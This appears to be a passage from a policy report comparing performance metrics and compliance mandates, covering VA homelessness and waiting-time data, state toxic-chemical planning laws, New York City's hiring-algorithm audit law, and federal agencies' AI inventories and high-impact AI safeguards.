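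Leaders also responded differently to bad figures. By its own account, HUD used its meetings to look for obstacles, though a GAO review found that some local VA staff misunderstood how VA used program data to judge performance. In the waiting-time system, a long wait put pressure on the clerk who had recorded it. At one location, supervisors received lists of schedulers who had recorded waits of more than 14 days, and clerks changed dates to keep their names off the lists. Helman had told her supervisors in 2012 that she wanted everyone to be very ethical and to report any order that broke the rules, but this did little good while the posters, the lists and the pay all encouraged staff to record short waits.

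All four differences favored the homelessness goal, so we cannot tell from two cases which mattered most. But there is some reason to emphasise who controlled the data. O'Toole and colleagues report that VA also held medical center directors accountable for results on homelessness. Directors were therefore under pressure on both targets, but the known falsification was in the waiting-time data, which their own staff entered. Independent data collection seems necessary for an accurate metric wherever people's pay or careers depend on the result. It need not cover every record, since a sample of 226 appointments was enough to expose the misreporting in Phoenix. But accurate data does not by itself improve results, as the figures for homeless people who were not veterans show.

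### The answers for the two targets

1. **Did VA and HUD produce the figures on time?** HUD published the January 2025 homelessness count in late May 2026, after a delay that its secretary blamed on a government shutdown, Smart Cities Dive reports. Volunteers had already carried out the next count by then. Phoenix managers received waiting-time data every week, but it was wrong.

2. **What did they cost?** There seems to be no total for either. The homelessness count relies on volunteers, so it is probably cheap compared with the housing. For waiting times, VA spent more than $75 million on a new scheduling system that it cancelled in 2009 without getting anything usable.

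3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** The homelessness goal had one main metric, which was rough but consistent. Other ways of describing success were weaker. Delaware won federal recognition in 2016 for "effectively ending" veterans' homelessness, which meant that it could house veterans quickly, and Jennings found that its count rose from 55 in 2011 to 94 in 2025. VA also reports an output, the number of veterans it houses, which was nearly 49,000 in fiscal year 2026 according to Kime (2026), in *VA works to provide stable housing for homeless veterans*. That output can rise while the outcome gets worse. VA placed 11 percent more veterans in permanent housing in 2022 than in 2021, yet the next January's count was 7 percent higher. Phoenix had several metrics for access to care, and none of those the inspectors tested was reliable.

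4. **Did decisions change?** Yes, in both cases. VA changed whom it housed and on what terms. At Phoenix, clerks and managers changed how they booked appointments, often to the patients' disadvantage.

5. **Did outcomes improve?** Far fewer veterans are homeless, mainly because the government paid for housing. Nobody can say whether waits at Phoenix got shorter before 2014, because there is no honest earlier figure to compare with the 115 days.

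## Two mandates on private firms: toxic-chemical plans and hiring-algorithm audits

Unlike federal agencies, which answer to Congress and the president for their plans and metrics, private firms answer to owners and customers, and they can gain or lose money by complying with a mandate. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals, and pollution fell more at the factories these laws covered than at others. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to audit certain hiring software for bias and publish the results, but few have published anything.

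### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

The factory laws are planning mandates, which require an organisation to analyse its own risks and write a plan but do not prescribe the result. Scholars call this approach management-based regulation, after Coglianese and Lazer's (2003) paper *Management-Based Regulation*, which compares it with two older approaches. A technology standard specifies what equipment a factory must install, and a performance standard specifies how much pollution it may emit, whereas a planning mandate leaves both choices to the factory.

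The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse how they use these chemicals and how the chemicals flow through their plants. Each firm must evaluate technologies, procedures and training that could reduce its use, and write a plan. A planner authorised by the state certifies the plan, and the firm sends the state a report on its planning. But the firm does not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it because the state treats it as proprietary.

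Coglianese and Lazer cite a 1997 survey in which about 80 percent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, even though a firm could easily comply by writing a plan without carrying it out. The figure overstates the mandate's effect, because one small project was enough to count and some plants would have made the changes anyway.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, provides a better test. She used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants subject to state planning laws with plants that were not. Plants under the laws had larger decreases in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means using or creating less of a chemical instead of treating the waste. The plans were supposed to encourage source reduction, so this second result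 makes it more plausible that planning caused the fall in pollution.

States that adopt planning laws may also be stricter about pollution in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the plans. A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, uses differences in when states adopted their programs and how they designed them, and also finds strong evidence that such programs can affect toxic releases.

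Both studies use release figures that the plants themselves report. A working paper with the same main title points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower these figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that starts measuring carefully may discover releases it had missed, so its reported pollution could rise while its actual pollution falls. A plant that expects nobody to check could report lower releases even as it pollutes more.

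The gains are also likely to shrink over time, because plants make the cheapest savings under their first plan and eliminating a particular solvent is a one-time gain. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude from several empirical studies that such strategies can reduce pollution, but probably not by enough, or reliably enough, to be the main means of environmental protection.

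### When a planning mandate suits a problem

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule depends on how easily the government can measure the result it wants and how similar the regulated firms are. If the government can measure pollution easily, it can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can specify the equipment. A planning mandate makes most sense when neither condition holds.

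Chemical accidents are rare, so a plant with no accidents last year may still be dangerous, and no simple test can show whether it handles chemicals safely. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, federal rules to protect workers from these accidents covered more than 25,000 very different facilities. Each firm knew far more about its own equipment than an inspector could.

That knowledge helps the public only if the firm has a reason to use it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, C. It learns M, its net gain from carrying out the plan, only after that decision. M may be negative. The regulator can impose an expected penalty of P1 for failing to plan and P2 for failing to carry out the plan. An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the firm has to pay it.

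A firm that has a plan will carry it out if M is greater than −P2, meaning that any loss is smaller than the expected penalty for doing nothing. It will make a plan if its expected gain, E(M), minus C is greater than −P1. Without penalties, there are four possibilities.

| Does planning look worth its cost? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
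| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts law is based on the assumption that many firms are in the second row. These firms don't look for savings because the search seems unlikely to pay for itself, but once the law makes them look, they find projects they want to carry out. The state's environmental agency describes the aim as finding reductions that "make economic sense" for the facility. The law could therefore reduce pollution even though it doesn't require firms to carry out their plans.

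However, Coglianese and Lazer think the situation in the fourth row is probably the most common. A food company has some interest in avoiding contamination, but investigators often struggle to trace an illness to a particular plant, so the company does not bear the full cost of its mistakes. US food safety rules therefore require processors both to write plans and to follow them.

Forcing firms to act on their plans can discourage them from looking for problems. Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose it also has a 10 percent chance of finding a hazard that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix. Its expected loss is now $100,000, plus the cost of planning. Unless the penalty for not planning is large enough, the firm is better off not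 looking. If it has to look, it has a reason to hide what it finds. An AI developer that must act on the results of its own safety tests could face the same incentive.

The regulator therefore has to be able to judge the plans. The main drawback of planning mandates, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), is that regulators find it difficult to know whether firms are planning responsibly. For example, in the early years of the food safety rules, the Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at one product line each time, according to Coglianese and Lazer. In about half the inspections that line was not running, so the inspector could check only paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

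The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether a plant's plan was good. They could check only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all their plants' plans could take up to five more years. More inspectors would not have solved this problem without the right training.

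### What New York City requires of employers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

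Local Law 144 requires measurement and disclosure but not a plan. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure rules as an elementary form of planning mandate if their purpose is to make managers pay attention to a problem. The law has that purpose, but it is also meant to help job seekers avoid biased tools.

The main metric is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

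impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men (50 percent) and 60 of the women (30 percent). The impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 for women and 1 for men. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The audit must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

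Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The 0.6 in the example would therefore be a reason to investigate further, though it would not prove that the employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

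A few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). Eleven employers had published both.

The 5 percent figure probably overstates how common published audits were, because the sample, drawn mostly from employers that hired Cornell graduates, also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search. But the students missed some audits. The researchers later wrote to employers, and two of the 26 that replied supplied audits the students had not found.

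The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where nobody would look. Only some of these explanations would be breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Notices are even harder to count than audits, because an employer can legally send them to applicants by email or post.

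The main cause is the law's narrow definition of a covered tool. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. So two employers can use the same software and only one has to audit it. An employer can also avoid the law by describing its hiring process differently, and job seekers cannot check that description. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

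Some employers probably withheld unfavourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, workers in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate that rule. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the students began, although it may have stopped using the tool.

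### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected more audits in *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it.

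Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the very small share of low ratios in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count it here. Many employers published figures that could look bad in court, which suggests that withholding was far from universal.

A ratio above 0.8 was often poor evidence that a tool was fair. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores give all groups about the same results, whatever the real tool does. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same software. An employer may then publish an audit that reveals little about its own hiring, particularly if its cut-off score differs from the others'.

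Missing data is a more common problem. Applicants often do not give their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits left out some people for this reason. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of men and 90 out of 200 women, or 45 percent. The impact ratio for women is 0.9. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the true rate for women would be 90 out of 250, or 36 percent, and the ratio would be 0.72. If it selected them all, the rate would be 140 out of 250, or 56 percent, and women would be the most selected group, with a ratio of 1.

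Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent, which is still too high for a reader to treat a published ratio as settled.

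*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Coglianese and Lazer had warned that private auditors may go easy on the firms that pay them. New York's law requires auditors to be independent, but employers still choose and pay them.

### What the State Comptroller found

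The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. But applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, let alone whether the law covers that software. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper, the audit called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. So even an applicant who recognised a breach and tried to report it could easily have failed.

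The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available. The 17 potential problems are not proven violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

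The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and tool demonstrations. Demonstrations could help with the coverage problem, because an inspector could see how an employer uses a score, but better reviews of published audits would still miss every employer that publishes nothing. The law remains in force, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) still describe the enforcement gaps as significant in an August overview for employers.

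### Why the factory laws had more effect

The two mandates gave firms different incentives to comply. A factory that uses less of a chemical spends less on buying it and disposing of waste, so a good plan can pay for itself. An employer pays for an audit and gets a document that could help a rejected applicant sue. Even a ratio above 0.8 does not protect the employer from a lawsuit. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, M is often negative for the employer, so compliance depends on the penalties.

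Those penalties were weak. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year, but an employer that sees a 1 percent chance of being caught faces an expected fine of only about $5,500. The employer's lawyers may reasonably consider that a smaller risk than publishing evidence of discrimination.

Employers also had more discretion over whether the law applied to them. Massachusetts bases coverage on the quantity of chemicals a firm uses, which an inspector can check against physical stocks and purchase records. In New York, coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, and there may be no record of that. Federal agencies have similar discretion when they decide which of their AI uses count as high-impact. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that produces a simplified score or ranking of applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

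Researchers could evaluate the toxic-chemical planning laws because they had data from outside the planning process. Plants across the country report their toxic releases to a federal inventory, which allows a comparison with states that have no planning laws. The plants supply these figures themselves, so the data are not fully independent. New York has no equivalent data for hiring algorithms. The audits are the only systematic public figures on these tools, and they come only from employers that chose to publish. They also don't show how fairly people would have judged the same applicants.

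Regulators' capacity probably explains less of the difference. Massachusetts saves itself work by having authorised planners check plans, but Bennear's result covers 14 states, not all of which necessarily supervised planning closely. Where firms benefit from their own plans, a regulator can get results with fairly little effort. New York needed a much stronger regulator because employers had so much to lose by complying.

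These are only two cases, and they also differ in subject, period and level of government. Still, private gain seems the most important difference, because it explains why factories carried out their plans when nobody could force them to.

### The answers for the two private mandates

1. **Did firms produce the documents on time?** Massachusetts made a missing plan fairly easy to detect by requiring certification and a report to the state. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 successors to only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, in which case they no longer needed an audit.

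2. **What did they cost?** Nobody seems to have added up the cost of either mandate. New York also passed some of the cost on to readers, because it has no central collection of audits. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the 116 that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** The factory laws were mainly about plans, and the release figures used to judge them came from the plants. Local Law 144 has one main metric, which auditors did not calculate consistently. No impact ratio should be above 1, since the formula divides by the highest rate, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one that was.

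4. **Did decisions change?** At many factories, yes. In New York, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a wider retreat. Avoiding the tools is a real change, but it may not make hiring fairer, because human recruiters can be biased too.

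5. **Did outcomes improve?** Toxic releases fell more at plants under planning laws, which is better evidence of improvement than exists for GPRA or PART. Nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because the published audits do not show how most employers use these tools or whom they reject.

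## AI plans, inventories and risk rules inside federal agencies

Federal agencies now have to write plans for their use of AI, publish a list of those uses and apply safeguards to the riskiest ones. These duties resemble GPRA's, and auditors have already checked compliance with many of them. Agencies largely decide for themselves which tools need the safeguards, much as employers in New York decide whether the city's audit law covers them.

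### A bill to require metrics for every use of AI

The clearest example of an AI objective-and-metric plan comes from a bill that Congress never enacted. The *AI for Agency Impact Act* (2021), which Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced in July, would have required most federal agencies to write an "AI Strategy, Objectives, and Metrics Plan". It exempted independent regulatory agencies.

Some of the plan would have been general. An agency had to explain who oversaw its AI, what ethical principles it followed, how it protected data and how people supervised the AI. The more demanding part covered every AI the agency was using when it wrote the plan. For each one, the agency had to provide:

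- performance objectives, with metrics that "clearly reflect or convey the intended purpose" of the AI
- a process for regularly checking the AI against those metrics, including a plan to find and reduce risks
- evidence that the AI relied on good data, including where its training data came from
- the amount of drift the agency would accept, meaning gradual change in the data or the model

The agency also had to set objectives and metrics for each opportunity it identified to use AI in future.

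Each agency would have sent its plan to OMB, its inspector general and two congressional committees, with progress reports in 2023 and every two years until 2033. The first progress reports would have been due before the plans. The plans were due 180 days after OMB issued guidance required by the AI in Government Act of 2020, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that OMB had still not issued that guidance in December 2023.

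The number of metrics was a bigger problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's July 2025 report on generative AI, 11 agencies listed 571 uses of AI for 2023 and 1,110 for 2024. If each use needed only two metrics, such as one for accuracy and one for time saved, the 11 agencies would have needed 2,220 for 2024, or about 200 each. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration had 31 key metrics in its strategic plan under GPRA. The real number would have been somewhat different because the lists included some uses that were only ideas and others that had ended.

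The bill also did not distinguish between trivial and dangerous uses. A tool that summarises meetings would have needed the same documents as one that helps doctors read scans. Congress had already faced this problem under GPRA, and in 2010 it told agencies to pick a few priority goals.

### The Pentagon's duty to set AI metrics

Congress did enact a similar duty for the Department of Defense, in section 226 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2022 NDAA, Section 226*. The secretary of defense had 180 days, until June 2022, to review where the department could use AI and to establish "performance objectives and accompanying metrics". These had to cover staff skills, AI modernization, war games, logistics and business functions such as budgeting. The secretary had to report to Congress within 120 days after the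 review.

The metrics under section 226 mainly measured the Defense Department's adoption of AI, such as how far it had built AI into its logistics. The department also had to assess its spending on testing AI. Section 226 did not require a metric of how well or how safely any AI performed, so the department could have met every objective without knowing whether its AI worked.

It is unclear whether Congress received the report. Two audits of the Pentagon's wider AI strategy suggest that the department was still working out how to create metrics two years after the deadline. In the first, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO examined nine AI strategies and plans and found that they did not fully describe the resources needed or the risks. It recommended guidance that included key performance indicators for AI, and the department agreed.

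In a new AI strategy published in November 2023, the department promised that outcome-based indicators would follow. The second audit, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), found that the plan for carrying out this strategy was still a draft in June 2024. A working group with members from 44 defense organisations had met twice that spring. It had a work plan for developing metrics but had not yet reported which ones it would use. The AI office objected that it was already following the guidance and that the guidance did not need a formal signature.

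Both auditors later closed their recommendations on metrics, GAO because the department had described a process for developing and assessing indicators, and the inspector general after receiving the finished guidance. Such a process is a reasonable start, but section 226 had required the metrics themselves by mid-2022.

Reorganisation probably explains part of the delay. Section 226 gave much of the work to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department merged with three other offices in February 2022, weeks after the law passed. Inspectors found more than 60 official documents that still assigned responsibilities to the four old offices. The new office was supposed to have a charter by June 2022 but did not get one until November 2024. The department reorganised the office again in August 2025. A year later, officials told GAO that they expected to finish the guidance on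 roles by April 2027.

Congress gave the Coast Guard the same duty a year after section 226, in a provision reproduced as AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 11227*. The Coast Guard had two years instead of 180 days, and it also had to identify the resources it would need, one of the things GAO had found missing at the Pentagon.

### Plans and inventories since 2020

An executive order of December 2020 required civilian agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. In a 2023 review of 23 large agencies, GAO found that three reported no uses of AI and the other 20 listed about 1,200, of which about 200 were in operation. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use, and two had listed tools that they later decided were not AI.

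GAO also checked other duties, such as planning how to update the inventory. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025 agencies had carried out only four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report on federal AI requirements.

That report counted 94 current requirements that applied to or affected the whole government. They came from five laws, six presidential orders and three guidance documents. The rules had also kept changing. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 contained more than 100 requirements, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, so an agency that was slow to comply might have avoided some work.

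The next large test was the September 30, 2025 deadline for agencies to publish plans for complying with OMB's newest AI rules. The largest agencies also had to publish an AI strategy. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, located roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies but could find neither document for nine of about two dozen large agencies. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown, but it began the day after the deadline, so it cannot explain why the documents weren't ready.

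Some of the plans look like passive compliance. The Departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration described obstacles to using AI in nearly the same words as the year before. The obstacles may well have been the same, but the agencies may also have reused the text because that was the easiest way to update their plans.

Other agencies reported new procedures. The Department of Labor had introduced a form for assessing the impact of each high-impact AI use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had written the risk management framework it promised in its 2024 plan. A working group set up by the Department of Energy had produced a checklist for deciding whether a use was high-impact. Officials can use such procedures every time they consider a new tool, so the procedures may matter more than the plans that describe them.

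Agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories, nearly 70 percent more than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 105 percent because it starts from a lower total for 2024.

Neither percentage is a good measure of how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA listed 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from changes in reporting, not any major change in use. NASA had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. If each use required two metrics, NASA would have gone from 36 metrics to 850 while doing much the same work.

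The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the presidential order. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), SBA officials said they could not determine why the agency had published none before, and cited missing records and staff turnover. By then the agency had less to report, because it had paused all its AI in March 2025 while it rewrote its policies. In April 2026, the only exceptions were seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

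The inventory was also incomplete. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general found the inventory left out a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency also had not finished its AI strategy or convened its AI governance board. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. In May, a House committee had advanced a bill to make the agency report on its AI every year. An annual report might help Congress oversee the agency, but the agency was already failing to produce the documents that existing rules required.

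### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

The strictest federal rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, which the memorandum defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must follow seven practices for each high-impact use.

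| Practice | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Document the AI's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment |
| Monitoring | Check for harmful effects after deployment |
| Training | Train the people who operate the AI |
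| Human oversight | Make people accountable for the AI and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Focusing on high-impact uses avoids the large number of metrics that Maloney's bill would have created. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses for 2025, so two metrics for each would come to 890, compared with about 7,200 if every listed use had two. But M-25-21 doesn't require metrics for high-impact uses. An impact assessment must support the AI's expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a written description is enough.

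The memo gave agencies a year, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to stop it. That consequence is more direct than any under GPRA, which only requires an agency that misses a target to explain why.

An agency could still keep a tool running without all the safeguards. Its chief AI officer could waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration were exempt if the chief AI officer approved them. The agency could also decide that the tool was not high-impact. The memo lists 15 purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's own chief AI officer why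 a particular use does not meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary of the explanation.

Agencies had actually had two years to prepare, because in March 2024 the Biden administration ordered similar practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The deadline for those practices was December 1, 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. FedScoop reported at the time that OMB had granted DHS short extensions for five uses.

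### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their inventories from before and after the deadline. The table shows its findings for the agencies with the most informative answers or updates.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
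| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
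| Energy | Relabelled two deployed Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Gave no comment and posted no updated inventory |

VA's response is the most important because the agency has most of the government's high-impact AI, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Its inventory shows that officials answered the questions about safeguards for all 90 deployed uses, but not that the safeguards work. VA also took four tools out of use, which suggests that officials did more than complete the form, unless those tools had already failed for other reasons.

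The five silent departments may have followed the rules. The memo requires agencies to document the practices and be ready to report them to OMB, which they could do without telling the public. As with the missing audits in New York, an outsider can't tell which of the departments complied.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information on safeguards. That figure probably overstates noncompliance at the deadline, because agencies had published most of those inventories in January and VA's update alone would have filled many of the gaps.

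Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy reported one, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies may have had little need for waivers, because deciding that a tool is not high-impact exempts it from all seven practices. A waiver usually lifts only some of them, and the chief AI officer must certify it again every year.

### The late update from Homeland Security

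DHS had more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, many of them in law enforcement and immigration. It updated its AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the July inventory with the January version.

The department had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards and reclassified one Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact. It retired four tools, including a system that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. The department did not explain the retirements. The deadline may have prompted them, but agencies also drop tools because they are costly or don't work.

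Other changes removed information. Customs and Border Protection had described the safeguards for an app that travelers use to verify their identity. In the new version, it stopped classifying the app as high-impact without giving a reason, and it deleted the descriptions. ICE moved its license plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt a tool from the safeguards, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the reader's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress".

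The update also revealed an error in January's inventory. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, although it had been in use since June 2025. GAO had earlier recommended that DHS take steps to verify its inventory, and such checks could catch this kind of mistake. DHS deserves some credit for correcting it publicly.

### Who decides what counts as high-impact

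The simplest way for an agency to avoid the safeguards is to drop the label. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 became high-impact under the new rules and 32 lost their special status. Eight uses that had not been marked in 2024 gained the high-impact label. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats.

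Most risky tools kept their label, and the number of labelled uses rose from 351 to 445. Their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent, partly because NASA listed research projects it had not listed before. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14 percent. These figures suggest that agencies were not relabelling tools on a large scale, but they don't include the later changes around the April deadline.

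The decisions not to apply the label are more worrying than the overall count. Agencies presumed that 110 uses were high-impact but then determined that they were not, about one for every four that had the label. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. In January, for example, DHS said that ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, was not high-impact because it produced only address data, FedScoop reported.

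Some of these decisions are easy to defend. The Energy Department's Copilot products are general office software, and most uses of them don't significantly affect anyone's rights. Requiring an appeals process for every email assistant would waste time officials could spend on riskier tools.

But the principal-basis test is hard to apply when AI advises a person who then decides. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover many more tools, including some that matter little, but officials would have less room to argue about whether it applies.

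In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's review is the basis for the decision. OPM wanted to help agencies it considered overly cautious.

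This reasoning is sound only if the review is independent. An official with 500 applications and an AI summary of each may accept the summaries without checking them, and the records could look the same as if the official had reviewed each application independently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that the AI's recommendations would probably strongly influence who gets hired. M-25-21 says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

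Agencies may also lack the staff for such reviews. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). This is one official's view, and it was not specifically about hiring. But if a tool is exempt from the safeguards because of human review, an agency that can no longer staff that review should have to reconsider the label.

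The SBA's fraud pilot shows why outside checks on these decisions are useful. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes detecting fraud against government services. Even if high-impact, the pilot might have been exempt from the safeguards if it was small and the chief AI officer had approved it. The agency should still have listed it, and the public would not have known about the dispute without the inspector general's review.

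### The answers for federal AI rules

1. **Did agencies produce the documents on time?** Often not. Nine of about two dozen large agencies had no visible plan or strategy in autumn 2025, whereas all 24 had met GPRA's first deadline in 1997. GPRA's deadline followed years of pilots and pressure from Congress. The AI rules changed with each administration, and nobody in Congress seems to have pressed agencies as hard.

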